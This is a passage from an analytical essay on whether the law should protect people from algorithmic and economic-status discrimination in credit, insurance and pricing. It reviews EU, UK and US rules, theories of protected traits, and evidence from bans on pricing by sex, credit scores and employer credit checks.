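| Michigan | Car | No ZIP codes or credit scores, but insurers may use approved territories and insurance scores based on credit reports |

These rules apply to all customers, who do not have to show that they are poor or that the insurer meant any harm. How much the rules help depends on their wording. In Michigan, for example, insurers may not use ZIP codes but may use territories they draw on a map. Credit rules are easier to write than territory rules, since a home insurer can do without a credit report but has to consider where the house is.

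A burglary premium that matches the claims would therefore be lawful in nearly every state. But many states follow a model law that bars insurers from refusing to cover a building solely because of its location, unless sound actuarial principles and actual or expected losses support the refusal. An insurer that refused to cover a whole poor district would need figures to justify this, much as it would in France.

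A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to make sure that their external data and models do not discriminate unfairly. Unlike the general rating standard, this law lists the traits it covers, which include race, sex and disability but not income.

### The British Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, lenders and insurers, introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023. The Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to set prices that are reasonable compared with a product's benefits. Insurers follow separate rules with much the same test of fair value.

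Firms may charge different groups different prices under the Duty, but they have to check whether each group gets fair value and whether some groups do worse than others. The groups don't have to share a protected characteristic. The FCA treats people with little capacity to absorb a financial shock as potentially vulnerable, so a lender has to consider how its products affect people on low incomes.

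For the burglary premium, this resembles a less precise version of the American rating standard. An insurer could defend a surcharge that reflected higher claims, but would struggle to defend a large extra margin in poor districts. The Duty does not give anyone a right to credit or insurance, so it is weaker against refusals. A lender may conclude that a loan the applicant probably cannot repay would not be a good outcome for her either.

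Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, and the FCA can fine the firm or make it change its prices. Customers who don't know that people in other districts pay less are unlikely to complain, so enforcement depends largely on what the FCA chooses to investigate.

The FCA also has a firmer rule, which since January 2022 has barred home and car insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge her as a new one. The rule restricts the price directly and doesn't mention poverty, age or any other trait. The burglary premium complies as long as the insurer charges new customers in the district the same.

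### Outcome or procedure

EU law does little to make companies change a price or reverse a refusal based on someone's income or address. Its bans on AI practices would require this but will rarely apply to ordinary lending or insurance, and its other rules mainly require explanations, notices and human review. Britain and the American states control some prices, chiefly in insurance, where the usual standard is the cost of covering the customer. Under that standard, an insurer may charge more for burglary cover only if the higher premium accurately reflects that cost.

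| Law | Who must comply | What it does for someone charged more or refused | Outcome or procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and right of access | Organisations in the EU that take significant automated decisions | Explanation and, often, human review | Mostly procedure |
| AI Act, ban on social scoring | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Stops scoring with unrelated data or disproportionate results | Outcome, but rarely applies |
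| AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Benefits agencies, lenders, life and health insurers, and their suppliers | Bias checks, impact assessment, explanation | Procedure |
| EU and New York price notices | Online sellers in the EU; most sellers in New York, but not insurers | Tells her that the price is personalised | Procedure |
| Maryland grocery law | Larger food shops and delivery services | Stops higher prices based on her data | Outcome |
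| American insurance rating laws | Insurers | Price must match expected cost | Outcome |
| State limits on credit history and territory | Insurers, mostly of cars | Removes a factor or reduces its weight | Outcome |
| UK Consumer Duty and renewal rule | Financial firms | Fair value; no higher price for renewing | Partly outcome, through the regulator or ombudsman |

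## Is being poor, or in a group made by an algorithm, like the traits the law protects?

Maryland's grocery law and the British renewal rule protect every customer, so neither required a decision about which traits deserve special treatment. Anyone who wants to add low income or an algorithmic group to a list of protected characteristics does have to make that decision, and needs to explain why the existing traits are on the list. The explanations lawyers and philosophers have offered support protecting poor people fairly well. They give almost no support for protecting users of a particular web browser, so protecting people whom only a model groups together needs a different justification.

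### Why the law protects some traits

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, surveys accounts of why the law protects certain traits before proposing her own. The most familiar is that people should not lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change, like their ethnicity. But the law protects religion, which people can change, and we might still want to protect someone whose liver disease comes from years of drinking. The law also often allows people to be treated differently because of traits they cannot change. For example, a minimum working age keeps children out of jobs, and an opera company may prefer people who can sing.

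Some writers account for religion and pregnancy by adding that certain choices are too important for anyone to have to give up to get a job or a flat.

Irrelevance to the decision doesn't explain which traits the law protects either, although others say it does, since ethnicity has no bearing on whether someone will repay a loan. The law forbids a shopkeeper to turn down a Black assistant because he expects racist customers to stay away, even though that reason is commercially relevant. Yet an employer is generally free to reject an applicant for her purple shoelaces, which have nothing to do with the job.

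The legal scholar Iyiola Solanke looks at stigma instead. She proposes ten questions about a trait, including whether people use it as a label, whether the label has a long history, and whether the people who carry it have little power or lose access to key resources. Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, reduces these to three. He asks whether the trait has a negative social meaning, whether that meaning is entrenched enough to call for protection, and whether the stigma is unjustified, which rules out traits such as being a war criminal.

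Tarunabh Khaitan, another legal scholar, argues that discrimination law exists to reduce "pervasive, abiding, and substantial relative disadvantage" between groups. The disadvantage must be likely to last and more than a minor inconvenience, and it will usually affect several areas of life, such as work, housing and health. The trait that defines the group must be either morally irrelevant, like ethnicity, or valuable, like religion. On this account, the law could protect unattractive people but not blue-eyed people, because only unattractive people do worse across many areas of life.

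Most writers also require a group to be socially salient, meaning that membership matters in how people deal with one another. The philosopher Sophia Moreau uses people with bushy eyebrows as an example of a group that fails this test. Eidelson disagrees and thinks an employer who hires by eye colour does discriminate, whether or not that is always wrong. The American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act gives his view some support. It bars employers and health insurers from using people's genetic predispositions against them, although people with such predispositions have never been a recognised group.

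The table applies the main accounts to three traits that AI systems use.

| Why the law might protect a trait | Low income | Postal code | Browser type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | Partly: many people cannot escape it | Partly: moving costs money | No: switching takes a minute |
| It reflects a basic choice | Rarely | Sometimes, for example to stay near family | No |
| It is irrelevant to the decision | Relevant to a loan, not to a school place | Relevant to burglary cover, hardly to a job | Apparently irrelevant, but it may predict something |
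| It carries a stigma | Yes | In poor districts | No |
| Its bearers are lastingly worse off in several areas of life | Yes | In poor districts | No |

Postal code passes the last two tests only where the district is poor. Davies (2022) reported in the *Guardian* that some employers judge CVs more harshly if the applicant's address is in a deprived area. Residents of rich districts don't face this treatment, so the case for protecting address is largely a case for protecting economic status.

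Wachter argues that irrelevance can't serve as a test once companies use machine learning, though it might seem to help the browser users. If software finds that people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, liking green is relevant to lending. A company could show in this way that almost any trait is relevant, so a law that protected only irrelevant traits would prevent almost no unfair decisions.

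### The case for protecting economic status

Olivier De Schutter, who succeeded Philip Alston as the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, made the case to the General Assembly in a 2022 report. De Schutter (2022), in *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, calls prejudice against poor people "povertyism". His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Companies and officials often treat people worse because they are poor, even when those people could pay or are qualified.
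2. This harms them in much the same way as discrimination by ethnicity or disability harms others.
3. The existing protected characteristics leave much of it untouched.
4. Nothing about poverty makes legal protection pointless or unworkable.

If all four are true, a legislator who accepts the present lists has no good reason to leave poverty off them.

There is reasonable evidence that people are treated worse because they are poor. In a French experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary shelter or a past job in a social enterprise, and found a net discrimination rate of 30%. A net rate normally means the share of cases in which employers preferred the other candidate, minus the share in which they preferred the candidate with signs of poverty. De Schutter takes the figure from ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement that campaigned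 for the French law. Some employers may also have doubted the skills of someone from a social enterprise for reasons other than poverty. It is harder to find another explanation for a Dutch finding that teachers recommended lower levels of secondary school to pupils from poorer families, relative to their test results, than to richer pupils.

De Schutter argues that the harm is similar because one disadvantage leads to another. Employers suspect that people from remote, poor districts will be unreliable because they travel further to work. Children in those districts often attend schools that prepare them less well for jobs, and those who expect employers to reject them have less reason to stay in school. He also cites an experiment in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, in which low-caste pupils solved fewer mazes when the researchers announced everyone's caste. The experiment shows what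 stigma can do, but people inherit their caste and cannot leave it, so the result doesn't show that low income has the same effect.

The third premise is that existing law has limits. De Schutter distinguishes inequality between groups, such as women and men, from inequality between people with higher and lower incomes. Claims about income now depend on an overlap with a listed trait, and that overlap is weaker in some societies than in others.

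American courts have refused to protect poor people as a class under the Constitution, so Evans, in *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination*, turns to statutes, a possibility she says has received little attention. She proposes adding socioeconomic status to the laws on employment, housing, education, voting, public accommodations and credit.

The fourth premise is the most disputed.

### Income can change

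Opponents say that poverty is neither an identity nor a fixed trait, because people move in and out of it. De Schutter accepts this in principle but replies that many people find poverty hard to escape. He could add that immutability is a poor test for the traits already on the list, since people convert, recover from illnesses and grow older. In *Carson* the Strasbourg court accepted country of residence as a status, even though people can move.

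The objection is stronger for someone whose income has dropped for a few months, such as a student or a person between jobs. Khaitan's requirement of lasting disadvantage would leave such people out.

### Income is relevant to a sale

Hardly anyone would call it discrimination when a baker who sells bread for €3 turns away people who do not have €3. De Schutter agrees that distributing goods by purchasing power is generally acceptable, but he sees two limits.

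One of his limits concerns essentials such as water, food and health care, which states should keep affordable. This is a good argument for subsidies and regulation, but it does little to establish whether the baker has discriminated. His other limit fits discrimination law better. It covers people who can pay but whom a company refuses because of their source of income or their neighbourhood. In the Argentine city of Mar del Plata, a telephone company would not install internet service for someone in a poor area that it called a "risk zone". The ombudsman of Buenos Aires considered this discrimination by "social position", a ground in Argentine law. The case resembles that of the applicants from postal code A.

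The burglary premium is a harder case. The insurer covers the customer but charges her more because burglaries are more common in her district, not because it doubts that she can pay. Neither of De Schutter's limits clearly applies to her, unless home insurance counts as an essential.

A trait's relevance to business decisions is also a better reason to let companies justify their rules than to leave the trait off the list of protected traits. An employer who avoids hiring women because some will take maternity leave has a relevant reason too, and the law still protects women. But income often bears on a sale and ethnicity seldom does, so companies would have to defend ordinary decisions far more often if the law protected income.

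### Poor people form no clear class

In *Rodriguez*, the Supreme Court objected that residents of poorer school districts were too varied a class to be suspect under the Constitution. This objection is weaker against a statute, because a legislature can later amend its list of protected traits, while a court that declares a trait suspect under the Constitution limits every state legislature. *Class as Protected*, an article published by the *California Law Review*, points out that American statutes already protect more traits than the Constitution treats as suspect.

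Some traits the law already protects do not define distinct, uniform groups either. Disabled people differ enormously from one another, and everyone has an age. Khaitan does not require the members of a group to share a culture, feel solidarity or even know that they belong to it.

A law that lists "wealth", as Belgium's does, spares courts from deciding who is poor enough to be protected. They only have to ask whether the company treated someone worse because of her wealth. De Schutter prefers "socioeconomic disadvantage", which protects only people at the bottom, so rich people could not use it to attack measures that reduce inequality at their expense. But a court would then have to decide who is disadvantaged enough. Although this is not trivial, courts already draw such lines for disability, as the Court of Justice did when it separated sickness from disability in *Chacón Navas*.

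### Poverty calls for redistribution

Many people think that poor people need money more than lawsuits. A single person in France on the minimum income would still be on it after winning a discrimination case, apart from any damages. In Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Fighting Inequality*, De Schutter responds to a related criticism from the historian Samuel Moyn, that human rights have done little about economic inequality. De Schutter answers that a ban on discrimination is one way human rights can address it. That is true to the extent that the ban opens up jobs and homes, but it does not change what the jobs pay.

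A better reply is that poor people have too little money and are also treated as worth less, and money addresses only the first harm. The legal scholar Sarah Ganty calls the second harm misrecognition in the title of an article that De Schutter cites, *Poverty as misrecognition*. The debate that led to France's 2016 law began when museum guards removed a poor family because they thought its smell might disturb other visitors. An extra €50 a month would not have prevented that. Redistribution and a ban on discrimination compete only if governments adopt the ban because it is cheaper.

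Some opponents add that judges should not decide how much inequality a society accepts, and that poor people should turn to politics instead. De Schutter replies that politics serves them badly. He cites a study of 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, which found that rich people's political power grows relative to poor people's as income inequality rises. This weakens the argument that poor people can get what they need by voting, but it doesn't show that judges would make better decisions about inequality.

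### From direct to indirect discrimination

These arguments are most convincing for direct discrimination, where a landlord rejects a tenant because she lives on benefits or a school gives a bright child poor advice. De Schutter wants the ban to cover indirect discrimination as well, including neutral-looking rules about residence, literacy or unemployment. That is a much bigger step, because any uniform price takes a larger share of a poor person's income. A €600 car insurance bill, for example, takes 5% of a €12,000 income and 1% of a €60,000 income. Unless legislators exclude ordinary prices, a company might have to justify the price of nearly everything it sells.

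A ban on direct discrimination alone would not cover most AI scoring, because a model can use an address or a type of phone instead of income. A legislator concerned about AI therefore also has to defend the more contested ban on indirect discrimination.

### Groups that do not fit the lists

Wachter uses "algorithmic group" for two kinds of group. In the first, people share a trait that anyone can understand but the law does not usually protect. Her examples include dog owners, video gamers, gamblers and poor people. In the second, people share something no language has a word for, such as an arrangement of pixels in their photos or a way of moving the mouse. Poor people are an odd fit for her argument, because most of it concerns groups with no history of stigma.

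She says that it is rare in practice to link an algorithmic group to a protected one, mainly because the link is hard to prove. A claimant may be unable to find out who is in the group or what defines it. A company can also mix its customers, on purpose or by accident, so that no protected group makes up enough of the people who lose out. Where a link does exist, the ordinary rules on proxies apply. Such links may be more common than she suggests. One of her examples is single parents, who are mostly women, as the Cnaf case showed.

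Without such a link, a claim is unlikely to succeed in the EU's courts. In *Parris* (2016), a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin challenged a pension rule that denied his civil partner a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed their partnership before he turned 60. Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until after he had passed that age. The Court of Justice found no discrimination based on age or sexual orientation alone, and it refused to combine the two into a new category. Since it would not combine two listed traits, it is unlikely to accept a combination of car model, postal code and birth year.

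Wachter therefore tests three ways to extend the law itself. The most direct is to show that algorithmic groups resemble the groups the law already lists. They mostly don't, for the same reasons that browser users don't. An algorithmic group can disappear when the model is replaced, so it seldom builds up a record of lasting disadvantage, and a person may belong to it for only a single purchase.

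Wachter then asks whether using such groups involves the same moral wrong. The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and Eidelson holds that it is wrong when it fails to respect them as individuals. Wachter concludes that every account assumes some attitude of superiority, which a bank that scores dog owners does not have. That conclusion is too broad. Moreau thinks it is wrong to make certain traits a burden to people when they choose a job or a shop, and a company can do that without looking down on anyone. Wachter mentions this view, and her own theory is close to it.

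Her last attempt starts from the purpose of the law. Many scholars say the law should close the gap between a disadvantaged group and a favoured one, but there may be no stable favoured group to compare with dog owners or pixel groups.

### Artificial immutability

Although all three attempts fail, Wachter thinks the theories behind them share an aim. Most scholars, whether they stress equality, liberty or dignity, accept that the law should secure people's access to things like education, work, credit and housing, so that they can pursue their own plans. For example, someone who wants to go to university can work for good grades because she knows that grades count and will go on counting. From this, Wachter concludes that a good criterion is stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and has a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision.

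Wachter's examples of AI-based criteria lack most of these marks. Lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll, whether they type in capital letters, and whether their Facebook friends have defaulted on loans. Job applicants have done better if they applied through Chrome than through the browser that came with their computer. Wachter calls such traits "artificially immutable". An applicant could change her browser, but she cannot control a trait she does not know about or understand, so in practice it is as fixed as her age. Wachter names five features that make a trait artificially immutable. She also argues that transparency is only a partial remedy, and the last column of the table applies this point to each feature.

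| Feature | Example | Would an explanation give the person control? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender does not reveal that browsers count | Yes, she can switch |
| Vagueness | A bank says that her Facebook friends matter, but not which friends help | Yes, if it is specific enough |
| Instability | The model learns new rules from new data | Only until the next change |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | Interview software tracks her eye movements | No |
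| Lack of a social concept | A pattern in her clicks counts against her | Hardly, because she could not tell what to do differently |

Since Wachter wrote, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on the right to an explanation has reduced opacity and vagueness where companies comply with it, but the other three features remain.

### Is control the right test?

Wachter writes that criteria should rest "solely on characteristics within a person's control", but she does not mean this strictly. She accepts that universities may select for intelligence and airlines for eyesight, and says that her theory establishes only that people lack control, which leaves open whether a company can justify the criterion. Taken literally, her statement would rule out much of insurance, since individuals do not control the burglary rate in their district.

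That answers the objection but leaves most of the question to the justification stage. There she relies on a "right to reasonable inferences", which she and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed earlier. Before using a model, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. A lender with good statistics on browsers could meet the accuracy requirement. It would be harder to show that a browser is an *acceptable* basis for refusing a loan, and control does not settle that question.

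Brand and Gornet, two researchers at Télécom Paris, face the same problem in their comments on a talk by Wachter. Joshua Brand says that the browser a person uses might accurately explain a refusal without being a valid reason for it. Most people would agree, but he doesn't say what makes a reason valid.

Unfair treatment of these groups may not be discrimination at all. Wachter objects that people cannot plan their lives around criteria they don't understand, but that objection would hold even if only one person were affected. Mélanie Gornet notes that a system that treats everybody badly would pass a test of equality between groups. It could still fail Wachter's test. This suggests that the remedy belongs in data protection or consumer law, neither of which requires the person to belong to a group. The right to reasonable inferences itself came out of data protection law. Wachter could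 reply that the people affected lose the same things as victims of discrimination, such as credit, jobs and homes. That is a reason to help them, though not necessarily through discrimination law.

Human decisions are often opaque too. A job interviewer may reject someone on a hunch he can't explain. But Kathleen Creel and Hellman, in an article Wachter cites, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is normally not a moral concern, while arbitrariness on a large scale can exclude people systematically and then needs a justification. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five refuse only about 3 good applicants in every 10,000. If they all use the same score, all five refuse the same 2,000. This is probably the best argument for special rules on algorithmic groups, and it depends more on how widely companies share a model than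 on whether anyone controls the criterion.

Applicants gain no lasting control over a decision by learning that it depends on browser type, even though browsers are easy to change. If Chrome helped and everybody installed it, browsers would stop predicting anything, and the company would turn to some other signal. The same is true of any criterion that works only while people don't know about it.

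Eidelson's account may serve some of these people better than control does. He thinks that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to what she has done with her life, as far as others can see it. Alice's complaint about the electricity deposit is that the company did not do this, and the complaint would stand even if the company published its rule. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that information about individuals takes time and money to gather, and that group statistics can be more accurate. His objection is fair for a new customer without a history, but it is weak here because the company could ask Alice for her old bills.

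### Stigma and opacity

The lender that refuses everyone in postal code A shows how little artificial immutability does for poor people. If the lender printed its rule in a newspaper, the rule would be clear, stable and backed by figures on loan defaults, and everyone knows what a postal code is. None of Wachter's five features would be present, but the applicants would still get no loan. An argument from stigma and lasting disadvantage does help them, because it gives them a complaint however openly the lender behaves.

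That argument does not apply to a job applicant judged by her web browser. People do not despise Internet Explorer users, and employers, landlords and doctors do not all turn them away. Her complaint is that the employer used a criterion she could not have known about, and the useful remedies are an explanation, a chance to present better evidence, and a duty on the employer to justify its criteria.

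The two problems overlap when the data reveal a person's wealth. Custers cites research in which consumers were even less willing to accept prices based on their device than prices based on their location, and he notes that the device a person can afford depends strongly on her wealth. Another example is van Bekkum and colleagues' insurer, whose software singles out poor customers without the insurer knowing. Those customers would need both an explanation and a law against indirect discrimination by economic status. That law would not help a well-off customer who paid more because of her browser, so she would get only an explanation.

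## What would a ban do to prices, credit and insurance?

Opponents of wider protection argue that a shop has to know whether a customer can pay, a lender whether she will repay, and an insurer what she is likely to cost. If the law makes companies ignore such facts, they say, other customers will pay more or the companies will stop selling. The Association of British Insurers made a similar argument in a research paper on pricing by sex, warning that a ban on a relevant factor "cannot be achieved without costs" and that consumers would ultimately bear them (ABI, 2010).

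For loans and income, the objection is hard to answer. A lender that never asked about income would lend to people who cannot repay, which would harm them as well as the lender. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to check a borrower's income and expenses, and to lend only if she is likely to repay. The French, Belgian and Spanish laws on economic status leave room for such checks because they let companies justify their rules. Economists have mostly studied flat bans, which forbid the use of a factor however accurate it is, so their results show the effects of a stricter rule than those laws contain.

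The objection is weaker for loans priced by address. If the default rates are 10% in postal code A and 4% elsewhere, as before, and we assume that all loans run for one year, defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no other costs, the lender must charge 11.1% interest in A and 4.2% elsewhere to break even. If the law required a single rate for all 10,000 applicants, that rate would have to be 5.5%. Borrowers in A would save 5.6 percentage points, while the others would pay only 1.3 points more because there are four times as many of them.

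### One premium for two areas

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes in each of two areas and expects claims of €300 a year per home in one area and €100 in the other. Ignoring its own costs, it would charge €300 and €100. If the law bans pricing by area, the insurer has to charge everyone €200, so each low-risk household pays €100 more and each high-risk household pays €100 less.

The low-risk households now pay €200 for cover that costs the insurer €100, and some may drop it. Economists call this adverse selection. The households that stay cost more to insure on average, so the premium has to rise, which gives more low-risk households a reason to leave.

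| Low-risk households that stay | Premium that covers the claims | Saving for each high-risk household |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €200 | €100 |
| 500 | €233 | €67 |
| 200 | €267 | €33 |
| 0 | €300 | €0 |

In the last row, the ban helps nobody. High-risk households pay the same as before, and low-risk households have no insurance, which they could have bought for €100 without the ban.

How far the market slides depends partly on how much people value insurance and whether they can find a lower price elsewhere. Someone willing to pay €250 for burglary cover will stay insured at €200. If only one insurer had to charge €200, a rival would offer €110 in the low-risk area and take all its customers there. A rule for the whole sector would prevent this. Insurers could still compete for low-risk customers in other ways, such as advertising only in quiet districts, so a regulator would have to watch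 for that.

Customers are even less able to leave when insurance is compulsory. Drivers in the EU must have liability cover, and American mortgage lenders usually require home insurance. But tenants don't have to insure their belongings, so a ban on the burglary premium would carry more risk of adverse selection than a similar ban in car insurance.

The sizes of the groups matter too. If the low-risk area had nine times as many homes as the high-risk area, the single premium would be €120. Each low-risk household would pay €20 extra, and few would give up their insurance over that. A ban is therefore fairly safe when it protects a small group at the expense of a large one, but not when the two groups are about the same size.

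Pooling helps poor people only if they are the customers who cost more to cover. If the high-risk area is a rich one with villas that attract burglars, the same ban makes people in the poorer area subsidise those in the richer one.

### Prices that follow income

Companies also set prices by what customers are willing to pay, and a ban can then leave poorer people without the product. Suppose a seller with no costs faces two buyers, one who would pay up to 100 and a poorer one who would pay up to 40. With a single price, the seller earns 100 by charging 100 and 80 by charging 40, so it charges 100 and the poorer buyer goes without. If the seller may set two prices, it can charge her 39 and still charge the richer buyer 100. It then earns 139, she gets the product, and he pays the same as before. Student discounts and reduced museum tickets work this way. In Belgium, where the law also protects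 rich people, the buyer who pays 100 could ask the seller to justify the discount.

The effect of a ban on separate prices depends on the mix of buyers. If two buyers would pay up to 40 and one would pay up to 100, a single price of 40 earns 120 and a single price of 100 earns 100, so the seller would choose 40. The ban would then save the richer buyer 60 and leave the price for the poorer buyers unchanged.

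This example assumes that the poorer buyer is the one who would walk away from a high price, but often she is not, because she has fewer alternatives. For this reason, Staples's online store tended to charge richer areas less when the *Wall Street Journal* investigated it in 2012. It usually gave a discount to customers who had a rival's shop within about 20 miles, and the reporters saw the same stapler at $14.29 and at $15.79 for people a few miles apart.

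Some invented numbers show why a ban would work differently in such a case. Suppose that a city customer and a poorer rural customer would both pay 100, but that the city customer can buy the product around the corner for 60. The store charges him 59 and her 100. If it had to set a single price, it would earn 118 at 59 but only 100 at 100, since the city customer would go to the rival. It would choose 59, and the rural customer would save 41. (With three rural customers for every city customer, it would keep the price at 100 and let the city customer go.)

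The effect of a ban on personalised pricing depends on what the seller's software measures. Prices based on a customer's budget tend to favour poor people, while prices based on the number of shops nearby, or on whether the customer has time to compare offers, tend to work against them.

### Car insurance after *Test-Achats*

Europe tested a flat ban on a large scale when the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* judgment ended insurance pricing by sex from 21 December 2012. Sex had affected car insurance premiums most for young drivers. The average British premium for comprehensive cover was £728 for men and £655 for women, but among drivers aged 17 to 20 it was £2,976 for men and £1,694 for women, according to figures that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) published on the day of the judgment.

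Within weeks of the change, the comparison website MoneySupermarket reported that premiums had risen by 22.1% (£231) for women aged 17 to 19 and fallen by 11.2% (£184) for men of the same age. Women of other ages typically saw no increase (Canadian Underwriter, *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%*, 2013). These figures imply that the gap between young men's and young women's premiums shrank from about £600 to about £180.

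A year later the increase had almost disappeared. Newcastle University (2016) cites a study of seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 by GoCompare, another comparison website. Premiums had fallen by £146 overall, and women aged 17 to 20 were the only group to pay more, by £9.

That does not prove the ABI's warning wrong. Premiums were falling for other reasons, and young women might have paid even less without the ban. Comparing prices before and after the ban shows how they changed, but measuring the ban's effect requires a group of customers it did not affect, and no such group exists because the rule applies to every insurer in Europe. The figures are also based on quotes, which include offers that nobody accepted.

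Men still typically paid more than women of the same age after the change. One reason may be that men drive more or drive more powerful cars, which raises insurers' costs regardless of the driver's sex. Another is that these traits can act as proxies for sex in the pricing formula. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) separates the two effects with data from a car insurer. According to the paper, insurers' standard approach is to leave sex out of the formula, which allows the other variables to act as proxies.

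As a simplified example, suppose men cost an insurer £600 a year in claims and women £400, whatever size of car they drive. Half of all customers have a large car, and 70% of those are men. The other half have a small car, and 30% of those are men. If the insurer stops using sex to set prices and uses car size instead, it will charge the average claims for each size, which are £540 for large cars and £460 for small ones. Men will then pay £516 on average and women £484, so £32 of the original £200 gap will remain.

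Aseervatham and colleagues compare such prices with a benchmark that removes the effect of sex without letting any other variable take it over. In the example, everyone would pay £500. An insurer can reach this price by including sex when it estimates the effect of the car, then charging all customers the average for sex. The insurer therefore needs data on the trait that it may not use, which is easy for sex and harder for ethnicity.

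The size of a car is a poor guide to its driver's sex. If a model combined hundreds of variables and predicted sex correctly for 95% of men and 95% of women, it would restore £162 of the £200 gap by the same arithmetic. A ban on a single factor therefore becomes less effective as insurers' data improve, unless the law also covers proxies. European law covers them to some extent. At the time of *Test Achats*, the law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that charging builders more because they have more crashes could be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men.

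### Credit scores and home insurance

Research on American home insurance is more useful for questions about poverty, because credit scores are more closely related to economic status than sex is. Credit scores do not measure income, but people who have trouble paying their bills tend to have low ones.

American insurers say they use credit scores because the scores predict claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called them "effective predictors of risk" in car insurance, according to The Chronicle's *New rule forces Washington residents with good credit to pay more*. Insurers also argue that without scores, low-risk customers would have to subsidize high-risk ones. Insurance Journal's *Are Credit Scores Fueling Hidden Insurance Costs for Consumers?* (2025) reports that the FTC also suggested scores made insurers more willing to cover risky customers, though at a higher price.

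An emergency rule in Washington State became an unplanned test of the argument in 2021. The state's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, banned credit scores in car, home and renters' insurance from June, saying the pandemic had made credit histories unreliable. Insurers could replace the score with a neutral factor that kept their total premium income the same. A court overturned the rule in October. Kreidler tried again, but lost for good in August 2022.

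Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Protection*, followed the same mortgages before, during and after the ban, so the condition of the house and the owner's past claims could not explain the changes. They sorted homeowners into five groups by credit score. Compared with the middle group, people with the lowest scores paid about $175 a year less on policies renewed during the ban, and people with the highest scores paid about $100 more. The ban closed about 70% of the gap between the top and bottom groups, but by September 2022 the gap had returned to its old size.

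This is good evidence that other variables did not quickly replace the score. Blonz and colleagues conclude that insurers cannot easily reproduce it. But the ban was in force for only about four months, and an insurer that expects a permanent ban has more reason to look for substitutes. California, Massachusetts and Maryland have had bans since the early 2000s, and the gap there is still more than 50% smaller than in other states. That comparison is less reliable because these states may differ in other ways.

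The study found no sign of adverse selection either. Customers kept the same amount of cover and the same deductibles (the part of a loss they pay themselves), and they were no more likely to fall behind on their mortgages. But the study covers only people with a mortgage, whose lenders usually require insurance. Tenants could have reacted differently.

PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' association, quotes an industry representative who says that premiums "shot up" across the state under the ban. People with good scores did lose out, but the study can't show whether premiums also rose overall, because it compares each group with the middle one. Still, a neutral factor that keeps insurers' total income constant gives them no reason to raise prices for everyone.

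Risk-based prices are also supposed to encourage people to prevent damage, but this is a weak argument for credit scoring. As *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market* points out, nobody lowers their risk of hurricane damage by improving their credit score. A surcharge based on postal code has a similar weakness, since a resident can fit better locks but can't prevent burglaries at her neighbours' homes.

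### Credit checks in hiring

Bans on credit checks for job applicants had worse side effects. About ten American states have restricted these checks since 2007, with exceptions for certain jobs, such as those in finance.

Bans on employer credit checks seem to have helped the people they were meant to help. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) compared unemployed people in financial trouble in states with and without a ban, using a survey that recorded people's employment week by week and asked whether they had been unable to meet essential expenses. The bans raised the rate at which these people found work by about 28%. On average they found a job roughly seven weeks sooner, which was worth about $3,700 each. Other job seekers did not do significantly worse, though the data could not rule out small losses that would cancel out the gains.

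Employers turned to other information after credit-check bans, however. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, analysed 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers in low-score areas asked for a college degree and work experience more often after a ban. They also found that employment rose by 1.9% to 3.3% in neighbourhoods with an average score below 620 but fell in those with an average between 630 and 650. Cortés, Glover and Tasci, in *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, found fewer vacancies in the occupations that the bans covered than in exempt ones.

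Black applicants fared worse under the bans. Clifford and Shoag found that the unemployment rate of Black people of prime working age rose by one percentage point relative to that of white people. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced Black job seekers' chances of finding work by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job seekers in their sample to test this, so the bans may well have both helped people in financial trouble and harmed Black applicants.

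This looks odd, since Black Americans have lower credit scores on average. Clifford and Shoag explain it with a model of an employer who combines what he learns about an applicant with what he assumes about her group. Suppose he hires anyone he rates at 50 or more, and gives the credit report and the group average equal weight. A woman from a group he rates at 45 on average has an excellent report, worth 65, so he rates her at 55 and hires her. A man from a group he rates at 55 on average has a poor report, worth 35, so the employer rates him at 45 and rejects him. Without the reports, the employer rates each of them at the group average, so he hires the man and rejects the woman. Bartik and Nelson add that interviews are a less reliable guide to Black applicants than to white ones, so a Black applicant loses more when the employer is not allowed to see her report.

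An employer who does this discriminates directly by ethnicity, which American law already forbids, but rejected applicants can rarely prove it. Insurance is probably different because insurers set prices with formulas that regulators can inspect, while a hiring manager can change his mind about what matters without telling anyone. Hiring software falls in between. The employer could test it for this effect, but the software also has far more substitutes available than a manager reading CVs.

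### How much extra do poor customers pay for their risk?

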